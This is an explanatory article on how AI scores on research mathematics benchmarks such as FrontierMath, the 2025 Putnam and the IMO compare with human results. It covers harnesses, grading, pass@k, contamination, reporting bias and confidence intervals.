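# Comparing AI and human performance on research mathematics benchmarks

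## From a test score to a claim about human mathematicians

Research mathematics benchmarks test how well AI systems solve problems at or near the level of professional research. Each benchmark has a fixed set of problems and a fixed way of running and grading systems on them. AI companies and independent evaluators run these tests and often report the results as comparisons with people. According to one such comparison, an AI system's score on the 2025 Putnam exam, an undergraduate contest in North America, would have placed second among the 3,988 students who took the previous year's exam. According to another, a system solves 98% of research-level problems.

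When Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024) announced FrontierMath, a benchmark of several hundred original problems by expert mathematicians, the leading models solved less than 2% of it. Models now solve nearly all of it. AI systems have also settled open problems, which are mathematical questions without a known answer. In May 2026, for instance, an OpenAI system disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, a famous problem about points in the plane. Such systems are clearly strong, but it is much less clear what a score or rank establishes about them relative to human mathematicians, because the same score can support very different claims depending on how the comparison is designed.

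### The parts of a comparison

In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) reduces claims about AI capability to a template: some AI tools, at some expense and with some human supervision, will accomplish some research-level tasks in some fields, with some success rate and at some level of correctness and quality. Each "some" is a blank, and filling the blanks differently gives a different claim. A comparison with people adds blanks for which people are meant and what rule was used to turn two scores into a rank.

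Evaluators almost always test an AI model inside a harness, which is software that calls the model repeatedly, gives it tools and checks its work. They also set a budget of text, time or money. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a page from Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs FrontierMath, describes one such set-up. The model may reason at length and run Python programs for up to 30 seconds each. It has a limit of one million tokens (short chunks of text), and at 660,000 tokens the harness forces it to submit an answer.

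Tools alone can change what a problem tests. The AIME is an American school contest that entrants take by hand. One of its 2025 problems was to count the ordered triples of positive integers a, b, c, none larger than 3⁶, for which a³ + b³ + c³ is a multiple of 3⁷. A short program can find the answer by checking all of the roughly 387 million triples, but a person working by hand needs a mathematical idea. No model had solved the problem without code when Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4’s math capabilities* came out in 2025, and the report advised readers to disregard the AIME scores that the company xAI had obtained by giving its model Python.

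A program can compare a number with an answer key, but a proof needs a grader, and graders differ over partial credit. Epoch AI describes the ideal as outside graders who follow a standard rubric and do not know which system wrote which solution. Companies that grade their own systems may use a different rubric or grade more leniently. A percentage score also does not show how many problems a system solved. xAI reported 62% for a version of Grok 4 on the USAMO, a six-problem proof contest. The system reliably solved three problems and sometimes earned partial credit on two others.

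A human baseline is the score that a stated group of people gets on the same problems under stated conditions. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for AI tests in chemistry and biology, requires evaluators to state how many people took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited, and any important difference between the human test and the AI's. Mathematics benchmarks should require at least as much. A rank or percentile compares a score with those of a reference population, and *Toward best research practices in AI Psychology* (2023) urges researchers to be specific about who is in that population. A score that beats 99% of the entrants in an open contest may be ordinary among the finalists.

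An estimated rank is the place that a system's score corresponds to in a table of human contest results, when the system never entered the contest. The estimate assumes that the contest's own graders would have given the same marks, and that the system worked under conditions close enough to the entrants'. It also depends on how the human scores are distributed. Where many entrants have nearly the same total, one extra mark can raise the rank by hundreds of places, but near the top it may not raise it at all.

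### What "research-level" covers

A "research-level" problem can be a hard question with a known answer, a result that a mathematician has proved but not published, or an open problem. Each type calls for a different kind of grading, and success on each means something different.

FrontierMath consists of hard questions with known answers. Epoch AI estimates that a typical problem takes a researcher in the relevant branch several hours, and that the hardest take several days. Tier 4, the most difficult part, has 43 problems, two of them public, so scores are normally based on the other 41. Each answer is a definite object, such as a number or a formula, that a computer can check, and a correct answer earns full marks whether or not the system could have proved it. *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of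 government bodies that test AI, warns that automating grading tends to favour whatever a machine can readily score. FrontierMath does not grade proofs, which are most of what research mathematicians produce.

First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, uses results that its contributors have proved in their own research but not posted online. Each problem therefore has a known solution, and its contributor knows roughly how hard it was to find. Expert referees read the proofs that the systems write. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, say that this design gives more nuanced verdicts than a yes-or-no check, but that the judgments are subjective and referees must repeat their work for every new system. They also suspect that the problems, which all had short proofs, may be too easy for current systems.

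Open problems come closest to what people usually mean by research. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes the AI results on them as an existence proof that AI can make highly significant contributions to research mathematics. But open problems have no answer key, so a benchmark needs another way to recognise a solution. One way is to include only problems whose solution is an object that is hard to find and easy to check, such as a particular graph. Most open problems, however, require a proof of a general statement.

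Evaluators can grade those with Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. An evaluator writes the conjecture in Lean, and the AI system submits a proof of it or its negation. In Adamczewski and Bloom's set-up, the proof is correct if a separate program confirms that it proves the identical statement, that it assumes nothing beyond Lean's three standard axioms, and that the whole argument passes through Lean's kernel, the small core that does the checking.

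People still have to confirm that the Lean statement means what the original conjecture meant, and judge whether a proof contains a new idea. Tao thinks it quite possible that a computer will soon confirm a proof of an important theorem that nobody, including the people who prompted the AI, can explain. Requiring proofs in Lean can also make a system look weaker than it is, since it may find a correct argument but fail to write it in Lean, for example because Lean's library lacks standard results that the argument relies on.

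### Why contests rank people and research does not

Everyone who enters a mathematics contest gets the same problems, the same time limit and the same marking scheme. A contestant's rank is their place in the list of total scores.

Mathematicians specialise, and number theorists and geometers have no common exam. In 2024, Besiroglu and colleagues wrote of the "collective prowess" of the mathematical community rather than comparing their models with any individual. That collective ability is about the only human quantity that a score across all of FrontierMath corresponds to. A single mathematician would presumably do badly outside their own branch, so an AI system that solves 98% of the problems would outscore any one person by a wide margin. The margin might vanish if the right specialist had a few days to work on each problem, since specialists wrote the problems. Both comparisons are legitimate,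 but they answer different questions, and a percentage alone does not show which one somebody has in mind.

A high contest mark is decent evidence of a person's wider mathematical ability, because people who solve hard problems can usually solve easier ones and have learned a lot of surrounding mathematics along the way. The same inference is less safe for machines. *New Report*, from the US standards agency NIST, covers a statistical study of 22 language models. On a test of difficult science questions, how hard a question was for the models was only weakly related to the difficulty label its writer had assigned. Different questions may be hard for models and for people, or the labels may be wrong for people as well. In either case, a model's success on a question labelled "expert" is shaky evidence that it can answer all the questions with easier labels.

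AI models and people can also reach the same mark in different ways. In timed school contests, a person has to spot the right approach fast. Epoch AI found that the models of 2025 mostly worked through long calculations, in one case a quadruple integral that a contestant would probably not have had time to finish. The same report lists activities that its tests could not measure, including making interesting conjectures and carrying a technique from one field into another. The mathematician Daniel Litt, whom Adamczewski and Bloom quote, finds that discovering the statement of a crucial lemma is often much harder than proving it, and benchmarks supply the statement.

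### One attempt or several

A system's pass@1 is the share of problems it solves in one attempt at each, and its pass@k is the share it solves at least once in k attempts. Pass@k can be much higher than pass@1. Suppose a system has a 20% chance of solving a certain problem each time it tries. It fails a single attempt with probability 0.8, and all five of five independent attempts with probability 0.8^5, or about 0.33. Its chance of at least one success is therefore 67% in five attempts, and 89% in ten. *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) gives the general formula, 1 − (1 − p)^k, where p is the chance of success per attempt.

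Evaluators do not know p. They run some larger number of attempts n, count the successes c, and work out how often a random choice of k attempts would include a success:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. With two successes in ten attempts, there are 252 ways to choose five attempts, and 56 of those contain only failures, so the estimate is 1 − 56/252, or 78%. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) recounts that Chen and colleagues introduced this estimator for AI systems that write code. It relies on the attempts being independent. Putting the observed 20% into the simpler formula gives 67% again, but *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) shows by simulation that this shortcut gives estimates that are too low on average.

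An average score over many problems can also mislead, because it doesn't show how much repeated attempts will help. A system that scores 20% on a benchmark will reach about 67% with five attempts if it has a 20% chance on every problem, but will stay at 20% if it always solves the same fifth of the problems and never solves the rest. Real systems fall in between. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports two runs of OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro on 48 problems, with somewhat different harnesses. Each run solved six problems, though not the same six, and together they solved eight. If every problem had the same chance of being solved, the expected total would have been about eleven. More attempts eventually stop helping much. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, published in October 2025, reports giving GPT-5 roughly 100 further tries at ten problems it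 had not solved. It solved none of them.

Best-of-n also starts with many attempts, but the system submits only one of its n solutions, chosen by a selection step. According to Epoch AI, MathArena, a project that tests models on contest problems, did this with n = 32. The model compared its own solutions two at a time in a knockout tournament, and only the winner went to the human graders. MathArena had earlier found that this method nearly doubled performance on proofs.

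The distinction between best-of-n and pass@k matters a great deal when comparing systems with contestants. A contestant may try several approaches but submits one script, and so does a system under best-of-n, even if it has done far more work to produce it. Under pass@k, someone else picks out the correct attempt afterwards, which is help that contestants don't get. This objection mostly disappears with Lean, because the checker identifies the correct proof among the failed attempts, but the computation spent on those attempts remains a difference.

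### Contamination, reporting bias and the choice of problems

Contamination means that a problem, its solution or a near copy appears in a model's training data or in anything the model can look up. It can raise a score without any gain in ability. The tester who examined Grok 4 for Epoch AI found that one version searched the web so readily that it often found write-ups of the problems he wanted it to solve. The usual defence is to keep problems private. A held-out set goes further, because the evaluator also keeps its problems from the developer whose system is under test.

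Adamczewski and Bloom treat contamination as a spectrum. At one end, a model reproduces a solution already in the literature. Towards the other, it combines known results and techniques, as many human proofs do, in a way that can count as legitimate research. Open problems rule out the plainest form of contamination because no complete solution exists to copy, but the published literature may still be only a small step from a solution.

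Reporting bias arises when people announce successes but not failed attempts. Adamczewski and Bloom call the result "a numerator without a denominator" because the public learns that a system solved a problem, but not how many problems it was tried on. That number can be large. In early 2026 two mathematicians started a database of AI attempts at Erdős problems that included the failures. It showed a success rate of one to two per cent, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem*. Those models are now old, so the rate is out of date, but it shows that AI systems succeeded less often than the announcements suggested.

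The choice of problems can raise or lower a score. According to Adamczewski and Bloom, many of the Erdős problems that AI systems solved were obscure questions that yielded to small modifications of well-known techniques. A benchmark full of those would overstate any system's ability. For their own benchmark, Bloom chose 68 conjectures from the 652 open problems on his website of Erdős's problems, based on their apparent difficulty and interest. A low score on that list is compatible with a much higher success rate on open problems in general. Discarding every question that current models can answer also lowers scores, at least until the next models arrive.

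### How much a small test can show

Even a fair, honestly reported test involves luck. Suppose a system can solve 70% of all problems of a certain kind, and an evaluator draws ten of them at random. The system will solve exactly nine about one time in eight, and a reader who sees only "9 of 10" can't tell that its true rate is 70%.

A 95% confidence interval is a range for the underlying success rate, calculated by a method that should capture the true rate 95% of the time. The textbook version takes the observed share p̂ of n problems solved and adds and subtracts 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n). This is unreliable for high scores on small tests, which are common in comparisons with mathematicians. For a perfect score the interval has zero width, which would mean that ten correct answers out of ten prove the system never fails. Wilson's interval, from 1927, avoids this problem by including every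 possible true rate θ for which p̂ lies within 1.96 × √(θ(1 − θ)/n) of θ.

| Score | Textbook 95% interval | Wilson 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 7 of 10 | 42 to 98% | 40 to 89% |
| 9 of 10 | 71 to 109% | 60 to 98% |
| 10 of 10 | 100 to 100% | 72 to 100% |
| 40 of 41 | 93 to 102% | 87 to 99.6% |

So a score of 7 out of 10 is compatible with a system that fails more often than it succeeds, and with one that solves nearly nine problems in ten. The "98%" comes from a score of 40 out of 41, which is far more informative but still compatible with an underlying rate of 88%.

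Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, tested the textbook confidence interval on simulated evaluations with known true rates. With 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and coverage was worse on smaller tests. They recommend Wilson's interval or a Bayesian one, and they name FrontierMath and the AIME among the small tests affected. On larger tests the choice hardly matters. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance* (2026) gives an example with 264 successes out of 300, for which the textbook interval is 84.3 to 91.7% and Wilson's is 83.8 to 91.2%.

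Official guidance from the International Network now tells evaluators to report intervals, run several trials on each problem, and make sure that human baselines are also statistically robust, since a baseline from a handful of people has a wide interval. NIST distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on exactly these questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. The intervals in the table are for generalized accuracy, which a claim about research mathematics requires. Someone who cares only about the 41 problems in Tier 4 can ignore the chance involved in selecting them and consider only whether the system would solve the same 40 again.

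Wilson's formula also assumes that the problems are independent random draws, which they rarely are. Seven of Bloom's 68 conjectures concern Sidon sets, which are sets of whole numbers in which every pair of members has a different sum. He acknowledges that one new insight might conceivably settle all seven. When problems are related like this, the true uncertainty is wider than the formula's interval. No such interval accounts for contamination or a wrong answer key.

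The last difficulty is saturation, which occurs when scores are so close to the maximum that the benchmark no longer separates systems. If a system solves 40 of 41 problems, its successor can gain only one more, however much better it is. Saturation also makes it harder to compare AI with humans, because a test on which all strong participants get nearly everything right cannot show who is stronger. Greg Burnham argued in a May 2026 newsletter, which appears in Epoch AI's *AI in math*, that designers of new reasoning benchmarks must give up at least one of four things: text-only problems, short tasks, easy grading, or the superiority of human experts.

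## The Putnam exam of 2025: an estimated rank among 3,988 students

The William Lowell Putnam Mathematical Competition is an annual exam for undergraduates in the United States and Canada. Mexico joined in 2024 under a pilot programme, according to The Brown Daily Herald's *Brown places top 10 in Putnam competition for first time* (2025). Students work alone through two three-hour sessions on a Saturday in December, with a two-hour break between them. Each session has six problems, labelled A1 to A6 in the first and B1 to B6 in the second. Each problem is worth ten points, so the maximum score is 120.

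Most Putnam entrants score close to zero. The *2024 Putnam Competition Announcement of Winners* (2025), from the Mathematical Association of America, which runs the contest, lists a top score of 90 among 3,988 entrants. The median was 2, and nearly 1,200 students scored zero. Goshen College, a small college, had one entrant that year, who scored 14. Only two students in the college's history had done better, according to its *Math Competition Results*.

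### How Nous Research arrived at second place

On 9 December 2025, three days after that year's Putnam exam, the startup Nous Research released Nomos 1, a model trained to write mathematical proofs in ordinary language. The company said the model had scored 87 out of 120 on the exam, with full marks on eight problems. VentureBeat quoted its announcement as saying, "This score would rank #2/3988 in 2024".

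The company ran Nomos 1 on the problems outside the contest and had one person mark the solutions, which the MAA's graders never saw. It then looked up the model's score of 87 in the table of 2024 scores, where one student ranked first with 90 and a score of 87 ranked second.

Nous Research's *Nomos* describes the harness the model used to answer the twelve problems. By default, the harness runs up to 32 workers in parallel. Each worker picks one of the problems with the fewest solutions that the model has given full marks, writes a new solution and marks it out of seven. The workers stop when every problem has four solutions with full marks, or 15 minutes before a three-hour limit. For each problem, the model then groups the solutions by their conclusion and keeps the group it judges correct, even if that group is not the largest. It runs a knockout tournament among the remaining solutions,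 a form of best-of-n, and submits the winner.

The grader, who had once finished in the Putnam's top 200, marked anonymised solutions. Nous Research also ran Alibaba's Qwen3-30B, the base model from which it had built Nomos 1, in the same harness, where it scored 24. The company concluded that the gap between the two models came largely from its training and data "rather than the harness".

The control run supports only part of that conclusion. Both runs used the same harness, so the 63-point gap is good evidence that the extra training helped. Measuring how much the harness contributed to the score of 87 would require a run of Nomos 1 without it. The training may also have made the model a better judge of solutions, since by default the same model writes them, marks them and runs the tournament.

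### The right year's table

Nous Research had no 2025 table to use. A few days after the exam, Emory University (2025) had only just sent its students' scripts to the organisers. The official results came out in 2026, and in MAA's *2025 Putnam Announcement of Winners* (2026) a score of 87 is tenth among 4,329 entrants. (An updated notice, MAA's *Results of the 86th William Lowell Putnam Mathematical Competition* (2026), raises the number of entrants to 4,335.)

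Tenth place is still an exceptional result, but the best student scored 110, not 90. The top five students, named Putnam Fellows, all scored at least 99.

Top scores were much higher in 2025 than in 2024. Five students scored at least 80 points in 2024, and 20 did in 2025. None of the top 504 students in 2024 got full marks on A6 or B6, the last problem of each session, but in 2025 six students did on A6 and twelve on B6. The exam may have been easier for strong students, or the strong students may have been better. The tables don't show which explanation is right, but a comparison within one year doesn't depend on it.

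The median score was 2 in both years, so it does not reflect the change in difficulty. The share of students who scored zero even rose, from 30% to 40%.

The two years can be compared by matching ranks instead of scores. Tenth place in 2024 took 74 points, so 87 points in 2025 was roughly equivalent to 74 the year before. This assumes that the leading students were about equally good in both years, which is plausible for consecutive years but less so over decades. A score of 87 would have placed fifth in 2003, second in 2012 and sixth in 2013, according to *Statistics on the 2003 Competition*, *Statistics on the 2012 Competition* and *Statistics on the 2013 Competition*.

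The company gave the year of its table in the announcement. VentureBeat overlooked this and reported 90 as "this year's top score", which made Nomos 1 appear to be three points behind the best student when the true gap was 23.

Right after a Putnam exam, the problems are new to every model, but there are no human results to compare with. By the time the results are published, solutions have been online for months. DeepSeekMath-V2 scored 118 on the 2024 exam, which can be compared directly with that year's top human score of 90, but the exam was almost a year old by then. The best procedure is to test a model immediately after the exam and compare its score with the official results once they are published.

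### AxiomProver's claim to first place

AxiomProver, a system from the startup Axiom Math, writes its proofs in Lean, so it doesn't matter how lenient a grader is. Axiom Math says in *From Seeing Why to Checking Everything* (2026) that an official proctor handed over each session's problems after the session began. AxiomProver had solved eight of the twelve problems when the exam ended and solved the other four over the following days.

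Carina Hong, who leads the company, later told Thought Economics that Axiom had "scored 90 out of 120". She said this score would have beaten all of the roughly 4,000 people who took the previous year's exam and matched a Putnam Fellow, a title she equated with being "top five in the world".

A score of 90 requires nine solved problems, but AxiomProver solved its ninth after the exam ended. It had solved eight by 3:58 pm and nine by noon the next day, according to Blockchain News' *AxiomProver Solves 9 of 12 Putnam Problems via ThinkyMachines Tinker*, which relayed the company's posts. Its score within the time limit was therefore 80, which would have placed fourth in 2024. A score of 90 would have tied for first in 2024 but placed seventh in 2025. A top-five finish in the Putnam also doesn't mean a top-five rank in the world, since nearly all of the world's undergraduates study in countries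 that don't take part.

Other Lean systems did as well or better, with more time. *Seed-Prover 1.5* (Chen, Chen, Du and colleagues, 2025) reports that ByteDance's system of that name solved 11 problems within nine hours. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Numina-Lean-Agent*, solved all 12 with a harness built around Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Kung, Song and colleagues (2026), in *LEAP*, also solved all 12, using Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and compared their result with the correct human figures for 2025.

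The table below looks up each result in both years, counting ten points for every problem solved in Lean.

| Score | Result | Place in 2024 (of 3,988) | Place in 2025 (of 4,329) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | Base model in the Nomos harness | 374th | 597th |
| 60 | Seed-Prover 1.5, problems solved within three hours | 45th | 64th |
| 80 | AxiomProver at the end of the exam | 4th | 19th |
| 87 | Nomos 1 | 2nd | 10th |
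| 90 | AxiomProver the next day | 1st | 7th |
| 110 | Seed-Prover 1.5 after nine hours | 1st | 1st |
| 120 | AxiomProver after some days; Numina-Lean-Agent; LEAP | 1st | 1st |

### Time, parallel work and repeated tries

The two rows for Seed-Prover 1.5 describe the same run. Six of its eleven proofs took three hours or less, and the slowest took nine. Shortening the deadline from nine hours to three drops the system from joint first to 64th. Even three hours per problem is generous, because a student has three hours for six problems. The developers also allowed each problem up to 40 days of computing on one H20, an Nvidia chip. Fitting that much computation into nine hours would require more than 100 chips running at once.

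Numina-Lean-Agent worked without parallel runs, which makes it easier to compare with a student. Its proofs took 65 hours in total, including 34 for A5. If it had been given 180 minutes per session and had known in advance which problems to attempt, it could have finished at most three problems in each session, again for 60 points. The budget was about $50 per problem, except for B6 (about $300) and A5 (about $1,000).

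Elapsed time doesn't measure all the work either. Nomos 1 kept to the three-hour sessions, but its 32 workers could do up to 96 hours of work in each. Axiom Math's *AxiomProver at Putnam 2025* lists 354 minutes for B5, a second-session problem that the company counts as solved before the exam ended. That session lasted 180 minutes, so the figure may add up the time of several agents.

Contestants also sit the exam once, with whatever preparation they have had. In the forum discussion under Liu's *Numina-Lean-Agent solves 12 problems on Putnam2025* (2026), Joseph Myers, a contributor to Lean's mathematical library, asked whether the developers had frozen the system before the exam or adjusted it after seeing how it did on these problems. Myers thought that adjusting it would make the work much more like a collaboration between people and AI. Liu replied that the agent itself had decided to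 split A5 into parts, and that the team had worked out the budgets afterwards. But Liu and colleagues also write that they adopted the splitting strategy because the model had repeatedly got stuck on a key step of A5 in earlier experiments, which makes it hard to read their perfect score as the result of a single sitting.

The same paper shows how much the harness can affect a model's score. Claude solved four problems without a tool that first drafts a proof in ordinary language, 11 with the tool, and 12 once a separate agent handled the hard step of A5. In the 2025 table, going from four problems to 11 raises the estimated rank from 231st to joint first. Kung and colleagues found an even larger gap, since Gemini 3.1 Pro on its own solved none of the problems in Lean in 128 attempts at each. An estimated rank therefore applies to a model with a particular harness and budget.

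A system's rank also depends partly on luck. Liu and colleagues report that Aristotle, a prover from the company Harmonic, solved ten of the problems and failed on A5 and B4. Kung and colleagues ran it twice and counted nine, with failures on A5, B5 and B6. Ten solutions would place fourth in 2025, and nine would place seventh. In the forum discussion under Zhao's *AxiomProver solves Putnam 2025* (2026), Myers recommended that each system make many independent attempts at every problem, so that researchers could gather statistics on how often it succeeds, how long it takes and which approaches it finds.

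### Proofs in Lean and marks out of ten

A Lean proof earns full marks or none, while a student can earn partial marks. On most exams this would make the two scores hard to compare, but the Putnam's graders also come close to all-or-nothing marking. The 507 leading students of 2025 handed in about 3,550 solutions. Only 15 of those solutions got a mark from four to seven, and the rest got three or less, or eight or more.

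Counting each Lean proof as ten points is therefore a fair approximation, with some error in both directions. Students lose a point or two for small slips that a checked proof cannot contain. On the other hand, AxiomProver received no points for its four unfinished problems. Partial credit of up to three points for each could have raised its score from 80 to 92 and its rank from 19th to seventh.

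The same marking pattern makes the unofficial grading a larger worry for Nomos 1. If an official grader had found a serious gap in one of its eight perfect solutions and given it three points or less, its total would have dropped to between 77 and 80, and its rank to between 19th and 23rd. Blind marking prevents favouritism towards one system, but it can't ensure that a single grader is as strict as the MAA's graders.

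Writing proofs in Lean also changes which problems are hard. Of the 507 leading students, 412 got full marks on A1 and only six did on A4, but AxiomProver took 110 minutes on A1 and 107 on A4. On A5 it used the same natural idea as the company's mathematicians, who could have sketched the argument in a couple of paragraphs, but its Lean proof ran to 2,054 lines. Seed-Prover 1.5 and Aristotle failed to solve A5, although more students did well on it than on A4 or A6. An AI system and a student with the same total score can therefore have quite different abilities.

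### Why a high percentile is easy to reach

The median score was 2 points, so a system needs very few points to beat most of the field. One complete solution, worth ten points, was enough to beat 60% of the entrants in 2025. The base model in Nous Research's control run got a fifth of the available points and would have beaten 86%. A score of 67 was in the top 1%, as was the winner's 110, so "better than 99% of contestants" could mean any score in that range.

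Because so many students have low scores, a single point also changes a rank much more at the bottom than at the top. In 2025, going from nine points to ten raised a student's rank by 353 places, while going from 94 to 99 raised it by one. Near the top, a rank depends on what a few students happened to score. Three students scored exactly 87, so with one point less, Nomos 1 would have ranked 13th instead of tenth.

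The entrants also vary widely in ability. In 2024, 222 of them came from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), according to MIT News. They made up less than 6% of the field but took 69 of the top 100 places. Beating the average entrant is almost no evidence of how a system would do against those students, so its place and score are more useful than its percentile.

None of the entrants competed as a research mathematician, and they wrote short solutions to problems that the exam's setters had already solved. A high rank is evidence of skill at that kind of problem. Journal acceptances are better evidence about AxiomProver's value for research. By May 2026, five journals had accepted human-written papers containing its proofs, the company said in Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026).

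The Putnam is now of little use for distinguishing the best systems. According to a leaderboard in *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* (2026), one system had solved 668 of 672 past Putnam problems in Lean by January 2026, at an average cost of $68 per problem.

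## The International Mathematical Olympiad, 2024 to 2026: medals and test conditions

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is an annual contest for school students under 20. Each country sends a team of up to six, but the contestants work alone, with pen and paper. They attempt six problems over two days, with four and a half hours each day for three problems. Each problem is worth seven points, so a perfect score is 42.

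The best AI scores on the contest were 28 points in 2024, 35 in 2025 and 42 in 2026. AI systems got much better at these problems, but the test conditions also changed. Even within a single year, developers reached the same score with different amounts of time, help and outside checking.

### How a score becomes a medal

The Jury, which consists mainly of the national team leaders, sets the minimum score for each medal after the marking, so the score needed for gold can change from year to year. *Analysis of IMO medal boundary choices* (Myers, 2026) quotes the rules, which allow at most half the contestants to receive medals unless two thirds of the Jury vote to exceed that, and require the numbers of gold, silver and bronze medals to be roughly in the ratio 1 : 2 : 3. About one contestant in twelve should therefore get gold. Since 2015 the Jury has voted using charts that show how many medals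 each option would produce but not the scores behind them, to make it harder for leaders to favour their own students.

Students with equal totals get the same medal, so a large tie can greatly change the number of golds. In 2025, 26 students scored more than 35 points and another 46 scored exactly 35. The ideal number of golds was about 53, but the Jury could award either 26 or 72, and it chose 72. If the gold cutoff had been one point higher, that year's two best-known AI results would have earned silver for the same proofs. However, every formula that Myers tested also gives 72 golds, so the decision was not close.

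The table shows the leading AI scores beside the medal cutoffs from IMO's *Results* and, for 2026, from the British Mathematical Olympiad's *IMO 2026 results* (2026). The places are derived from the official rankings in IMO's *Team Score Distribution*.

| Year | AI score | Place among the students | Gold line | Silver line | Bronze line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 28 | 59th of 609 | 29 | 22 | 16 |
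| 2025 | 35 | 27th of 630, level with 46 students | 35 | 28 | 19 |
| 2026 | 42 | 1st of 666, level with seven students | 29 | 23 | 16 |

A medal is a much coarser measure than a rank. Gold medalists in 2025 ranged from first place to 72nd. A system with 34 points would have placed 73rd and received silver, while IMO figures put a student with 36 points in 12th place. Percentiles are also ambiguous because many students tied at 35 points. Only 4% of students scored higher than 35 and 89% scored lower, so a system with that score could reasonably be described as in the "top 4%" or the "top 11%".

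The same score also places differently from year to year because the papers differ in difficulty. According to the IMO table for 2024, 35 points placed fifth that year, compared with 27th in 2025. A score of 28 would have placed 59th in 2024, 148th in 2025 and 56th in 2026, and would have earned silver each time.

### 2024: silver level after days of computation

Google DeepMind (2025) describes its 2024 entry as a combination of two systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, which solved four of the six problems and scored 28 points, one point short of gold. The systems worked from versions of the problems written in Lean instead of the text that the students read.

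They also had far more time. Popular Science's *Human teens beat AI at an international math competition* says the computation took two to three days. Cline's *DeepSeek wins IMO Gold on 12 cents* (2026), a blog post by the company behind a coding assistant, adds that the systems solved one problem within minutes and took up to three days on the others. The quick solution alone would have scored seven points, below the 16 needed for bronze.

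59th place only loosely describes what the systems did, because no student had three days and nobody knows how the students would have scored with that much time. The result did show, for the first time, that AI could find complete proofs for four olympiad problems.

### 2025: three ways to solve five problems

A year later, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each reported a score of 35 points. Their models read the official problem statements, wrote proofs in ordinary language and kept to the students' time limit. Both solved Problems 1 to 5 and scored no points on Problem 6. The Express Tribune's *Google, OpenAI earn gold at high school maths contest* (2025), which relays a Reuters report, calls these the first AI results above the gold-medal cutoff.

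The companies prepared their models differently. Google DeepMind used a version of Gemini with a mode called Deep Think, which explores several lines of argument at once and can combine them. The company gave the model a collection of good solutions to earlier problems and put general advice about IMO problems in its instructions. OpenAI used an experimental model without tools or internet access, and said it had not built the model for the IMO.

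They also had different graders. IMO coordinators, who mark the students' work, graded Google DeepMind's solutions. Evan Chen, a coordinator in 2024 and 2025, explains in *IMO 2024 and 2025* (vEnhance, 2025) that the organisers agree on a marking scheme for each problem before the exam, which sets how many points the usual kinds of partial progress are worth. OpenAI had three former IMO medallists grade each proof independently, and a mark became final only when all three agreed. According to OpenAI researcher Noam Brown, the IMO had invited the company to a Lean version of the event about two months earlier, but OpenAI declined because it was working on proofs in ordinary language.

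Dawn (2025) reported that Gregor Dolinar, the IMO's president, confirmed Google DeepMind's 35 points as "a gold medal score" and said the graders had found the solutions clear and mostly easy to follow. But the mathematician Emily Riehl, in Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed*, quotes him as saying that the IMO "cannot validate the methods". He meant the amount of computation, any human involvement, and whether the results could be reproduced. The official mark therefore certifies only the written proofs, whereas a student's gold medal also certifies how the student produced the answers, because invigilators watch the exam.

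*IMO 2025* (2025), a blog post about that year's contest, calls claims of official grading "misrepresentations at best", because asking a few coordinators to check solutions is different from grading them through channels that all the officials endorse. The post argues that an arbiter outside the AI companies should set and publish the test conditions. *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* raises the concern that a company can keep quiet about a bad result, whereas the IMO publishes a student's mark even when it is zero. These are good reasons to want better rules for the next test, but they give little reason to doubt the 35 points, which the IMO's president confirmed by name.

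A third company, the startup Harmonic, also solved five problems and posted its proofs in Lean. ByteDance solved four, also in Lean. Riehl notes that the Lean systems needed the questions in a suitable form and took days to answer them. Among the three companies that solved five, Harmonic's proofs are the easiest to trust because a computer checked them, but its test conditions were the furthest from a student's.

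Publicly available models did much worse on the same exam. MathArena tested several, and Grok 4 got about 12% of the marks, or five points, when a bronze medal required 19. Riehl writes that none of five models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, produced a completely correct solution, while Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* credits Gemini 2.5 Pro with solving one problem, counting the best of four attempts. On either account, no model that the public could use in July 2025 was close to gold.

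Epoch AI's analysis still found the gold-level results unsurprising. Public models had shown in March that they had much of what olympiad proofs require, and the newer systems made better use of it. Only six students fully solved Problem 6 and 55 others earned partial credit, according to the programmer Simon Willison. The other 569 students scored zero, as did the AI systems. A score of 35 showed that a system could solve the five easier problems, but gave almost no indication of how close it was to solving the sixth.

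### Time, help and the choice of the best attempt

Just after the 2025 contest, Terence Tao, himself a former IMO gold medallist, argued that an AI system has no single level of ability that a test simply reads off. The result depends on the resources and help the system gets and on which results its developer reports. He made the point by imagining changes to the rules for a student team. The leader might:

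- allow several days for each problem, or put the students in a time machine where months pass during the exam
- rewrite the questions in a more convenient form
- allow computers, textbooks and internet searches
- let all six students work on the same problem and share their progress
- steer them towards promising approaches
- hand in only the best of their six solutions
- withdraw the team without telling anyone if it fails

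The students would still write every solution. But Tao thought a team that could not always reach bronze under the normal rules might reliably reach gold under some of these conditions.

Several items on the list describe what developers did. The 2024 systems had extra days and reformulated problems. Deep Think worked on several approaches in parallel and received general advice, although advice written before the exam helps much less than a hint about a particular problem. The time machine corresponds to computing power, because a company can keep to the four-and-a-half-hour limit while thousands of chips do work that would take one chip months. Tao said he would not comment on any company's own results unless it had disclosed its method before the contest.

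Riehl objects mainly to best-of-n selection, which she compares to several students working separately and then meeting to choose which solution to hand in. This arrangement would probably raise students' scores as well.

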